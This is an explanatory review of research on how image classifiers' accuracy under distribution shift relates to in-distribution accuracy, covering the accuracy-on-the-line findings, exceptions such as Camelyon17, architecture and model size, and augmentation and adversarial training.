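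$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Accuracy under shift is then a linear function of ID accuracy on the probit scale, with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Two linear classifiers with the same ID accuracy have nearly the same accuracy under shift, even if their weights or training are very different.

In the paper's simulation, $d$ is 100,000, $\alpha$ is 0.7, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1. These values give a slope of 0.7, so an in-distribution accuracy of 90% corresponds to 81.5% under shift, and 99% corresponds to 94.8%. If $\sigma$ is 1, the random term changes a classifier's accuracy by less than 0.2 points in at least 95% of cases. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed the line in the simulation, although the proof doesn't cover them.

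The model is much simpler than real photographs. For example, its line always passes through 50% on both axes, whereas lines fitted to real data also need an intercept. The model is more useful for suggesting what might break the relation than for matching real data.

### What breaks the line in the model

Step 4 fails if the shift direction depends on the classifier. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to point directly opposite to it, which makes the last term large and negative. Consistent with this, models with similar ID accuracy can differ widely on adversarial examples. Pre-training can instead put a model above the line if the extra data carry information about $\Delta$, because the weights then align more closely with it. When Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a distribution close to the shifted one, accuracy under shift rose and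 ID accuracy fell.

The line also breaks if the shift changes the shape of the noise, not just its size. If the noise has a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that it can vary more in some directions than others, the ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta})$. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by a constant divides this ratio by the same factor for every classifier, so the line holds. Adding equal noise in all directions changes the ratio by different factors for different classifiers, so the line breaks.

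Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have the same or different accuracy under shift, depending on the shift. In an invented example, feature A has a class mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and for feature B both are 0.1. A classifier that uses only A and one that uses only B both have 84.1% ID accuracy. If the shift doubles both standard deviations, both classifiers drop to 69.1%. If it instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, the A classifier drops to 76.0% and the B classifier to 54.0%, which is close to guessing.

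Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 images. When they added noise of equal strength in all directions, in-distribution accuracy explained 44% of the variance in accuracy under shift. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, it explained 93%. The theory doesn't explain why simulated fog gives a nearly perfect line, or why many corruptions follow a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

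### Shifts without a clear line

The most striking exception among natural shifts in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, the tumour task with an unseen hospital. Networks with 95% ID accuracy range from about 50% at the new hospital, which is chance, to 95%. The $r^2$ between ID accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital is 0.40. Averaging ten training runs of each network leaves it at 0.39, so random variation between runs is not the main cause. Among networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the $r^2$ is only 0.05. Random colour changes that imitate differences in staining between hospitals raise it to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over runs. However, all of those models have high ID accuracy, so the result is little evidence about weaker ones.

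The test set may be part of the problem. Its 85,054 tissue patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. To test the effect of this repetition, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR test sets of 10,000 images by altering a smaller set of originals in many ways. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or more. A large test set with many similar images can therefore behave like a much smaller one. Repetition in the training set worsened the fit much less.

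An early version of iWildCam had a related flaw in its ID test set. It split each camera's photographs at random between training and testing. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so some test images were near copies of training images. Fine-tuned networks all had high ID scores, but their scores on new cameras varied widely. The later version splits the photographs by date, and the relation between ID scores and scores on new cameras is much clearer. The lack of a linear trend can therefore be due to a flaw in the ID test set rather than to the shift.

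### How common is the line?

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) found in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* that these exceptions are common. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 36 datasets from ten tasks, using nine architectures pre-trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They varied the learning rate, training length, augmentation and amount of data, and retrained either the whole network or only its last layer. They then tested each network on the other datasets for its task, which gave 172 pairs of an in-distribution dataset and a shifted one.

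Wenzel and colleagues describe four patterns in how accuracy under shift relates to in-distribution (ID) accuracy across pairs of ID and shifted datasets. In some pairs, accuracy under shift rises steadily with ID accuracy. In others, networks with nearly equal ID accuracy differ widely under shift, which forms a vertical line when the two accuracies are plotted. Some pairs give a horizontal line near zero because nothing the networks learned carries over, and the rest give a shapeless cloud. The paper reports these patterns by task but doesn't count the pairs that show each one, though its list of datasets gives the number of pairs per task.

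| Task | Pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles) | 30 | Rising in almost all |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 12 | Rising in almost all |
| FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1 (cell microscopy) | 3 | Rising |
| PACS (four styles), VLCS (four photograph collections) | 24 | Rising or vertical |
| SVIRO (simulated car interiors) | 90 | Vertical in almost all |
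| Camelyon17 | 1 | Vertical |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps at four locations) | 12 | Horizontal or shapeless |

Roughly 45 of the 172 pairs, about a quarter, belong to tasks where accuracy under shift clearly rises with in-distribution accuracy. Even if every PACS and VLCS pair counted as rising, the share would be only 40%. Counting by task is fairer, because SVIRO alone supplies more than half of the pairs, all simulated views of car seats. By that count, five of the ten tasks show a clear rise.

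The vertical pattern on SVIRO arises partly because the networks hardly differ in ID accuracy. Their average ID error is between 1.4% and 4.7%, depending on the architecture, so ID accuracy cannot explain much of the variation in accuracy under shift. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that an easy ID test is the full explanation, because the same networks should then perform best under every shift, but the order looked largely random.

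The two studies also sampled different models. Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models range from pixel-based classifiers to strong networks, and a wide range of ID accuracy raises $r^2$ even if the scatter around the line stays the same. All the networks in the later study started from good pre-trained weights. This is a more realistic comparison for someone choosing among several good networks, and in this setting ID accuracy is a weaker guide than an $r^2$ of 0.99 suggests.

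### Can the relation reverse?

Higher ID accuracy did not systematically go with lower accuracy under shift in any of the 172 pairs. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that maximising ID accuracy remains a good strategy, and suspect that trade-offs are uncommon unless someone picks the test set adversarially.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) disagree. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, they report inverse relations on several real datasets, where the best accuracy under shift requires giving up some ID accuracy. They also criticise the common practice of using ID performance to decide which models to keep, because if there is a trade-off, this practice discards the models that would reveal it. The criticism may partly apply to the 172 pairs, since Wenzel and colleagues narrowed their learning rates and training lengths to those that had performed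 best in a preliminary search. One clear inverse relation refutes the claim that it never happens on real data, but doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify conditions that can cause a reversal. They distinguish signal features, which determine the correct label, from nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. Their classifier is linear with weights $\hat w$, and the shift adds a random vector to the nuisance features only. The theorem assumes the following about the classifier:

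- It uses $n$ nuisance features, each with a weight between $\tau$ and $M$ in absolute value.
- The average shift works against those weights. The number $\gamma$ measures how strongly (it is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in the Gaussian model).
- Its scores for the inputs it labels positive are at most $C$, and $C$ is no larger than $\tau\gamma n$.

If the components of the shift are independent and $\sigma$ bounds their spread, the probability that the shift flips a positive answer is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

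$$\Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Each nuisance feature lowers the score a little on average. With $n$ such features, the total reduction grows in proportion to $n$, but its random variation grows only with $\sqrt n$, so enough features will outweigh any fixed score. For $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 1$, the guaranteed error on positively labelled inputs is 34% with 30 nuisance features, 89% with 50 and over 99.9% with 100.

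Label noise can reduce accuracy under shift because a model cannot fit wrong labels using the signal features alone, so it has to put weight on nuisance features to memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues give a theoretical example in which sensitivity to nuisance features grows with the amount of label noise. In their linear simulations, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy at any noise level. With noisy labels, however, it lowered accuracy under shift, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

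The argument depends on the assumption that the shift works against the weights. In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, the shift direction is random, so it is almost perpendicular to the weights. If the direction of the average shift here were also random, $\gamma$ would shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ and the guaranteed error would stop growing towards 100%. Sanyal and colleagues reply that the shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular and that a slight misalignment is enough. This is plausible when the model relies on a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in training but not after the shift.

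Their experiments used such correlations. In one, a network classified handwritten digits as below five or not, and the digit's colour gave a partly reliable hint. With few wrong labels, ID accuracy and accuracy under shift rose together, and with many, one rose as the other fell. In the other, the team altered FMoW so that world region correlated with the label, gave half of the training examples noisy labels, and fine-tuned more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher ID accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. The relation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker among networks that had not memorised all the noisy labels. Noise at that level is extreme, so the experiments show how the relation can reverse more than they show that it often does. Early stopping also looks like a fairly easy way to prevent the reversal.

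### Measurement without a clear line

Wenzel and colleagues compared several measures by how well they ranked networks under shift, averaged over tasks. Among the measures that need only ID data, ID error did best, with a rank correlation of about 0.49. Error on artificially corrupted images reached 0.44, but almost all of that came from its overlap with ID error, and the correlation fell to 0.01 after adjustment for ID error. Adversarial error and the probability assigned to the correct label also added little or nothing beyond ID error.

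Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, did not generally help predict accuracy under shift, because good calibration went with higher accuracy on some tasks and lower accuracy on others. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test set added some information, and accuracy on ImageNet's shifted test sets added hardly more than that.

The best predictor was accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task, which kept much of its predictive value after adjustment for ID accuracy. Using it requires labelled data from at least one more shift. A related finding, agreement-on-the-line, needs no such labels. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Baek and colleagues showed that how often two networks give the same answer on ID data correlates with how often they do so under shift.

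None of these measures replaces the baseline that effective robustness needs. On Camelyon17, ordinary networks with equal ID accuracy differ by up to 45 points in accuracy under shift, so a network 20 points above a fitted line may be within the ordinary variation. Relative robustness is better evidence there, measured over many training runs and preferably at more than one new hospital. Where the relation reverses, a fitted line would predict higher accuracy under shift for a model with lower ID accuracy. An intervention that deliberately gave up ID accuracy to gain accuracy under shift could then have an effective robustness of zero, even though it worked as intended.

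## Larger models and different architectures

A ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and a ResNet-50 about 25 million, and the larger network is usually more accurate on shifted data too. This gain in relative robustness may be all that matters to someone choosing a network for a new camera, but it does not by itself establish whether size or design also adds effective robustness.

Two studies from 2020 reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, but they measured robustness differently and used different shifts. Taori and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture adds little robustness beyond what higher ID accuracy would bring. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that larger models improve robustness on real-world shifts, and presented several of their findings as a rebuttal of earlier work by Taori's group. However, they mostly compared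 error rates, or the gap between ID error and error under shift, without calculating effective robustness.

### What extra size buys

The clearest result on model size is from ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. The table shows accuracies calculated from the error rates reported by Hendrycks and colleagues. ID accuracy is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet, and the attention module in the second row lets a network relate distant parts of an image.

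| Network | Parameters | ID accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50 with attention module | not listed | 93.0% | 36.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25.0 million | 92.9% | 37.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 93.2% | 41.3% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 88 million | 93.8% | 42.5% |

The larger network is more accurate on ImageNet-R by 5.2 points in the ResNet family and 4.8 points in the ResNeXt family. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the gap between in-distribution (ID) and ImageNet-R accuracy also shrinks, as it often does when ID accuracy rises.

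A better test is to compare networks with similar ID accuracy. The ResNet-152, the ResNeXt-50 and the ResNet-50 with attention are within 0.3 points of each other on ordinary images, yet the ResNet-152 is 3.6 to 4.5 points ahead of the other two on ImageNet-R. ID accuracy could explain this lead only if each extra point of it added at least 12 points on ImageNet-R. Between the plain ResNet-50 and the ResNeXt-50, which are about the same size, each extra point comes with a gain of only about 2. So size seems to give some effective robustness to renditions. However, this compares only a handful of networks, and retraining a network can change its results by about a point.

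On the clothing photographs of DeepFashion Remixed, however, a larger ResNet gains slightly less under shift than on ordinary test images. The dataset has eight shifted test sets, which change how large the garment appears, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. The score is mean average precision, a measure for images that can have several correct labels. A ResNet-152 scores 2.4 points higher than a ResNet-50 on ordinary test images (80.0 against 77.6) and 2.0 points higher on average under shift (57.1 against 55.1). Nearly half of the gain under shift comes from a single test set, of garments that nobody is wearing. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that only in-distribution performance seems to matter on this dataset.

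They suspect that larger models depend less on surface texture. A painting or an embroidery changes an object's texture, while a different zoom doesn't, so the explanation fits both results. It also fits their finding that larger models do better on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. But their size experiments don't measure reliance on texture directly. They also couldn't test size on their Street View photographs of shopfronts, because they could keep each version of that dataset for only 30 days. It is therefore unknown whether larger models help with the shift from North American to French shopfronts, where error rates roughly doubled.

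Larger networks and those with Res2Net, a modified ResNet design, also did better on ImageNet-A. These gains are weak evidence of robustness, because accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

### What the baseline can hide

The result from Taori and colleagues is strongest on ImageNetV2, where their standard models stay so close to the line that networks with the same ID accuracy have nearly the same accuracy under the shift, whatever their architecture.

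But the line is fitted to these models too. If making a network larger always raised accuracy under shift by more than other improvements did, and the more accurate networks in the testbed were mostly the larger ones, the fitted line would be steeper and the large networks would still have an effective robustness near zero. Zero effective robustness therefore means that a large network does as well as expected from the other standard models, which is not quite the same as size having no effect of its own.

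Miller and colleagues' results help rule this out for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, where deeper networks followed the same linear trend as the other models. The same pattern can't be assumed for every shift, and the ImageNet-R comparison suggests that renditions may be an exception.

### Does self-attention help?

Most vision models are either convolutional networks or transformers. A convolutional network such as a ResNet slides small filters over the image, so it combines information from distant parts only in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first layer. There are arguments in both directions about whether self-attention improves robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the hypothesis that it does, while Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLIMP* that attention is prone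 to picking up spurious correlations.

Comparing a published transformer with a published convolutional network rarely shows whether the design itself affects robustness, because the two often also differ in training data, augmentation and length of training. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding attention modules to a ResNet-50. On ImageNet-R, the module in the table above added 0.7 points, slightly less than the 0.9 points it added on ordinary images. A different module changed the score on the clothing photographs by 0.2 points. Attention did help with blurry photographs and synthetic corruptions. A ResNet with an attention module is still mostly a convolutional network, so these results are evidence about adding attention, not about transformers as a whole.

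Shabtay and colleagues replaced all the attention in CLIP with state-space models, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary. The image encoder of their model, CLIMP, is VMamba, which reads patches along four different paths across the image. They trained CLIMP and several transformer versions of CLIP on the same 12 million image-text pairs, with the same settings and with image encoders of similar size pretrained on ImageNet. CLIMP has two variants, one with a Mamba-1 text encoder and one with Mamba-2. Averaged over five shifted test sets, the Mamba-1 variant was 2.0 points more accurate than the best transformer, RoPE-ViT.

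The table compares RoPE-ViT with the Mamba-2 variant, whose ImageNet accuracy Shabtay and colleagues report in their comparison of model sizes. The last column is a rough calculation of the accuracy predicted for CLIMP by a line through RoPE-ViT's results, assuming a slope of 1 on the logit scale.

| Test set | RoPE-ViT | CLIMP (Mamba-2) | Predicted for CLIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 40.7% | 43.5% | |
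| ImageNetV2 | 34.4% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.3% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.4% | 27.0% | 29.7% |

CLIMP's lead on ImageNetV2 is expected from its higher ID accuracy. On the other three sets, it is less accurate than RoPE-ViT despite being more accurate on ImageNet, so its effective robustness would be lower than RoPE-ViT's under any baseline where accuracy under shift rises with ImageNet accuracy. Shabtay and colleagues suggest that VMamba's spatial features may transfer less well to strong changes of style.

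CLIMP's lead in the average comes from the fifth set, ImageNet-O, where it scores 49.8% and RoPE-ViT scores 40.1%. Without that set, the two models average 31.6% and 31.5%. ImageNet-O is an odd test of accuracy under shift, since its makers designed it to challenge methods that detect unfamiliar images. CLIMP also beats a CLIP model trained on 167 times more data on ImageNet-O. Shabtay and colleagues infer from this that architecture can matter more than the amount of data, but one adversarially filtered test set is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

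Which image encoder does better also depends on the text encoder. With LLaMA, a transformer language model, as the text encoder for both, VMamba averages 26.1% over 28 classification datasets and RoPE-ViT 27.3%. With Mamba-1 for both, VMamba averages 29.6% and RoPE-ViT 28.1%. Transformers also differ a lot from one another. RoPE-ViT, which has a newer way of encoding the position of each patch, beats a plain vision transformer by 4.4 points on ImageNetV2 and 4.9 on ImageNet-R. Those differences are larger than any between RoPE-ViT and CLIMP on the four datasets in the table, so "transformer" is too broad a category to be much use in predicting robustness.

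### Three thousand vision transformers

In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared transformers in far more detail. Their benchmark, OoD-ViT-NAS, has 3,000 vision transformers, while by their count three earlier studies had tested 3, 10 and 22 hand-designed ones under shift.

Training that many networks separately would take a great deal of compute, so they used three "supernets", large networks each trained so that many smaller ones can run on parts of its weights. They drew 1,000 designs at random from each supernet and tested them on eight shifted test sets. Four contain altered or generated images: ImageNet-C (corruptions), ImageNet-P (sequences of small changes), Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet-D (pictures from an image generator). The others are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O.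 For ImageNet-O, they measured how well a network detects unfamiliar images rather than its accuracy.

Ho and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to test how well ID accuracy predicts the ranking of networks under shift. This correlation is the share of network pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was highest on ImageNet-P, whose images differ least from ordinary ones, and relatively low on the other seven sets. Networks with the best ID accuracy for their size were generally not the best under shift. Ho and colleagues conclude that ID accuracy is not a very good guide to accuracy under shift.

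This challenges the baseline line less than it seems to, because the best and worst networks within each group of 1,000 differ by only 0.56 to 2.25 points in ID accuracy. Over such a narrow range, even a small scatter around the line reorders the networks. Wenzel and colleagues' car-interior data had the same problem.

The spread under shift is wider, at 2.74 to 4.86 points on average and up to 11.85 points on one shift. A linear trend between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift would predict some of this spread. One network in the benchmark has 81.5% ID accuracy and 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet-R. If the trend had a slope of 1 on the logit scale, a network with 2.25 points less ID accuracy would score about 3.0 points lower on ImageNet-R, and one with 0.56 points less would score about 0.8 points lower. ID accuracy could plausibly account for more than half of the average spread in the group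 with the widest ID range, but for less than a third in the group with the narrowest. The rest could be an effect of design, but the gap between the best and worst of 1,000 networks also includes a good deal of luck.

A network's size alone predicted its results moderately well. The table gives the rank correlation between number of parameters and result on each test set, averaged over the three groups.

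| Test set | Correlation with number of parameters |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-P | 0.45 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.43 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 0.39 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-D | −0.08 |

The correlation between parameter count and accuracy averages 0.36 over the shifted sets, lower than for ID accuracy. If size had a special benefit under shift, the correlation should have been higher on the shifted sets. It is clearly higher only on ImageNet-A, which is a poor test of this because accuracy on it rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Parameter count was still a better predictor than all seven of the specialised scores that Ho and colleagues tested for predicting a network's quality without training it.

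### Which parts of the design matter

Embedding dimension, the number of values a transformer uses to represent each patch, was the attribute most closely related to accuracy under shift. Its rank correlation with that accuracy was 0.65 when the other attributes were held nearly constant. Across the whole benchmark, the rank correlations were 0.19 for depth, 0.09 for the MLP ratio (the relative width of the layers between attention steps) and 0.07 for the number of attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer).

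The comparison does not test these attributes equally, because some vary much more than others. In the middle-sized group, the embedding dimension ranges from 320 to 448, a 40% increase, but depth ranges only from 12 to 14 layers. The number of heads and the MLP ratio vary randomly from layer to layer, so their averages hardly differ between networks. All 1,000 networks in a group also share weights from a single training run, and a quirk of that run could give the wider ones an advantage.

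Ho and colleagues therefore trained separate versions of a standard vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on ImageNet-R. The original model's accuracy was 41.6%. Increasing the embedding dimension from 768 to 840 raised it to 48.3%, while increasing the number of layers from 12 to 16 lowered it to 37.8%, even though the deeper network has more parameters. A much larger standard design, with 306 million parameters, reached 44.3%.

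That result favors width over depth, but the comparison gives accuracy on ImageNet-R without the matching ID accuracies, so a small training set may simply suit the wider network better. Ho and colleagues' explanation, that wider networks learn more from fine detail, is uncertain for the same reason. Wider networks did do better when only fine detail remained in the images, but they also did better on most unfiltered test sets. The experiments show higher accuracy under shift but don't measure effective robustness.

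### Building in rotation

Some architectures have a useful property built in instead of learning it from data. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) made ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, equivariant to rotation, meaning that turning an image by 90 degrees rearranges the network's internal features in a fixed, known way.

The network keeps four versions of each feature, one for each quarter-turn, and produces them by rotating a single filter. Later steps mix the four versions using weights that depend only on the angle between them. This weight sharing reduces the network from 50.3 to 8.4 million parameters. Trained from scratch on nine image datasets, it was on average 10.3 points more accurate on held-out images than the ordinary ConvNeXt.

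It also did better on three natural shifts. The ID gains in the table are the differences between the two networks' validation accuracies on the original datasets.

| Training data and shifted test set | ID gain | Gain under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets, Tsinghua Dogs | 15.22 | 15.26 |
| PCam (lymph-node tissue), Camelyon17 | 1.84 | 2.25 |
| SUN397 (scenes), Places365 | 2.74 | 1.49 |

The 15-point gain on Tsinghua Dogs is large, but the gain on the original Oxford Pets photographs is the same size, though the comparison is only approximate because Oxford Pets also includes cats. On scenes, the advantage shrinks under shift. Hölzl and colleagues present these results as a sign that the network has learned something general rather than merely memorised its training data. The results support that, but they give no reason to think the network is more robust than its ID accuracy predicts.

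Camelyon17 is the only case where the gain on new data visibly exceeds the gain on the original data, by 0.4 points. The equivariant network scored higher than the ordinary network on nine of the ten slides, by up to 8.8 points. However, on the logit scale, the 1.84-point gain on the original data (from 83.2% to 85.0%) corresponds to a larger gain in points at lower accuracies. If the ordinary network scored 75% on the new slides, a slope of 1 would predict a gain of about 2.5 points, so the surplus would disappear. Ordinary networks with equal ID accuracy also differ by far more than 0.4 points in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17.

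The amount of training data is a better explanation than the type of shift for where equivariance helps. In the fit by Hölzl and colleagues, the equivariant network's advantage in ID accuracy falls by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images and reaches zero at about 267,000 images. After pre-training on ImageNet and fine-tuning, the equivariant network was on average 2.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one over the nine datasets. On ImageNetV2, the pre-trained ordinary ConvNeXt led by 4.45 points. Extending the fit to ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would put the ordinary network about 6 points ahead in ID accuracy, so the amount of training data is enough to explain its lead on ImageNetV2.

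## Data augmentation and adversarial training

Data augmentation is the usual way to teach a network a property, such as rotation equivariance, that isn't built into it. The method alters the training images but keeps their labels. A network trained on images of each object at many angles, for example, can learn that the angle doesn't matter. Adversarial training works similarly, but the altered images are adversarial examples. Neither method needs new photographs, so one in-distribution test set is enough to measure effective robustness.

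Both methods can greatly improve accuracy on altered test images. Researchers disagree about whether this also helps with natural shifts.

### How the methods work

A network trained on one kind of distortion tends to memorise that distortion. A long chain of different distortions gives more variety but soon makes the picture unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, addressed both problems by blending several short chains:

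1. Choose three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights.
3. Average this blend with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the procedure to get a second altered version.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three images.

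The last step adds a term to the training loss. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and $M$ is their average, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss for the correct label $y$, KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term. The term is zero if all three predictions agree.

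DeepAugment takes a network that turns one image into another, for example to compress it or increase its resolution, and randomly damages it. It may set some weights to zero, flip their signs or scramble the signals between layers. The damaged network produces distorted images that still show the same objects, and the classifier learns from these together with the originals. The image-to-image network doesn't need to be trained. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.), which introduced the method, reports 42.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R for a version with random weights and 42.2% for the standard version.

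A style-transfer network makes stylised training images by repainting each photograph in the style of an artwork. This preserves the object's outline but removes most of its surface texture. The aim is to make the classifier rely more on shape.

Adversarial training solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

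For each image $x$, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$ within the size limit $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most, usually by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. With a typical limit of 4/255, no colour value changes by more than 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, which a person would hardly notice.

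Adversarial training tends to take about ten times as long as ordinary training and substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered images, according to Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet error rate was 46.2% after adversarial training, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training.

### Why synthetic robustness might carry over

Real cameras produce blurred and noisy pictures, so a network that handles simulated blur may also handle real blur. A more general argument starts from the hypothesis of texture bias, that convolutional networks recognise objects largely by surface texture. If augmentation makes texture unreliable during training, the network has to rely on other cues, such as shape. It should then do better on any natural shift that changes texture but leaves shape intact.

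But robustness often fails to carry over even from one synthetic shift to another. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on individual corruptions and on small sets of them, and the networks were mostly robust only to the corruptions they had trained on. Adversarially trained networks were less robust than ordinary ones to some corruptions, such as reduced contrast. AugMix carries over better. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues excluded every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, yet AugMix reduced the average error of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 29.0% to 12.5%, while adversarial training reduced it only to 27.2%.

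Some augmentation generalises beyond the exact alterations used in training. It might still fail on natural shifts, because a new camera position or an unfamiliar kind of building changes much more than texture and noise.

### Correlations between synthetic and natural robustness

Taori and colleagues tested the argument across their ImageNet models by correlating robustness to synthetic shift with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. They left out the standard models that define the baseline. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, so robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variance in effective robustness, and robustness to attacks accounts for almost none.

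The table shows the correlations for other natural shifts. Its ImageNetV2 values differ by 0.01 from those above because they come from a separate calculation in the same paper.

| Natural shift | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
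| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, runs of frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, runs of frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The low values for ImageNetV2 could hide a real relationship, because most models lie no further from the line on that test set than retraining alone could move them. But this doesn't support the argument, since it also means the interventions produced hardly any robustness on ImageNetV2 to explain.

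Robustness to some individual corruptions correlates better with natural robustness than the average does. For brightness changes, the correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 is 0.56 using the published corrupted images, but 0.34 using the team's own implementation of the same corruption. On ObjectNet, the figures are 0.48 and 0.11. Among several dozen corruptions and attacks, a few high correlations are likely by chance. Taori and colleagues also found that models they trained on brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness on the dataset shifts, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

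The benefit of training on altered images can be narrow. A network trained on changes of colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the test images had altered saturation, while an ordinary network lost 12. On runs of video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour corruptions. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5, and suggest that the earlier ones mainly reflected ordinary accuracy, which raises both scores. The two studies also cleaned their video data differently.

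### Adversarial training on video frames

The highest correlations in the table are between resistance to adversarial attacks and consistency across consecutive video frames. This makes sense because adversarial training trains a network to give the same output after a small change to the pixels, and neighbouring frames differ slightly. The adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

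Adversarial training made the networks more consistent from frame to frame, but it lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that most of them got fewer runs of frames right than networks trained without it. The ResNet-50 variants averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 of relative robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 3.9 and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

Simple corruption training did better on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, where the task is only to classify one frame per video. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG compression had an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, and one trained on Gaussian noise had 3.6 and 4.0. The test set has 2,530 images, so sampling error is about a point, too small to explain these gains.

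Taori and colleagues don't explain these gains, which did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts. The gains may arise because video frames are often compressed and slightly blurred, so training on corruptions prepares a network for them directly. The correlations fit this idea, since robustness to Gaussian and defocus blur is among the best synthetic predictors of robustness on anchor frames in both video sets.

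### Renditions, blur, shopfronts and clothes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested several claims about robustness on a wider range of natural shifts. They tested whether larger models, self-attention, varied augmentation and pre-training each help. They also examined three broader hypotheses: that texture bias harms robustness, that only in-distribution accuracy matters, and that gains on synthetic shifts don't carry over to natural ones.

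"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced four datasets, including ImageNet-R and DeepFashion Remixed, which consists of clothing photographs. A third contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr in 100 ImageNet classes.

In the fourth, StreetView StoreFronts, a network has to identify the type of business from a picture of its shopfront. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each shifted test set changes only the camera, the year or the country.

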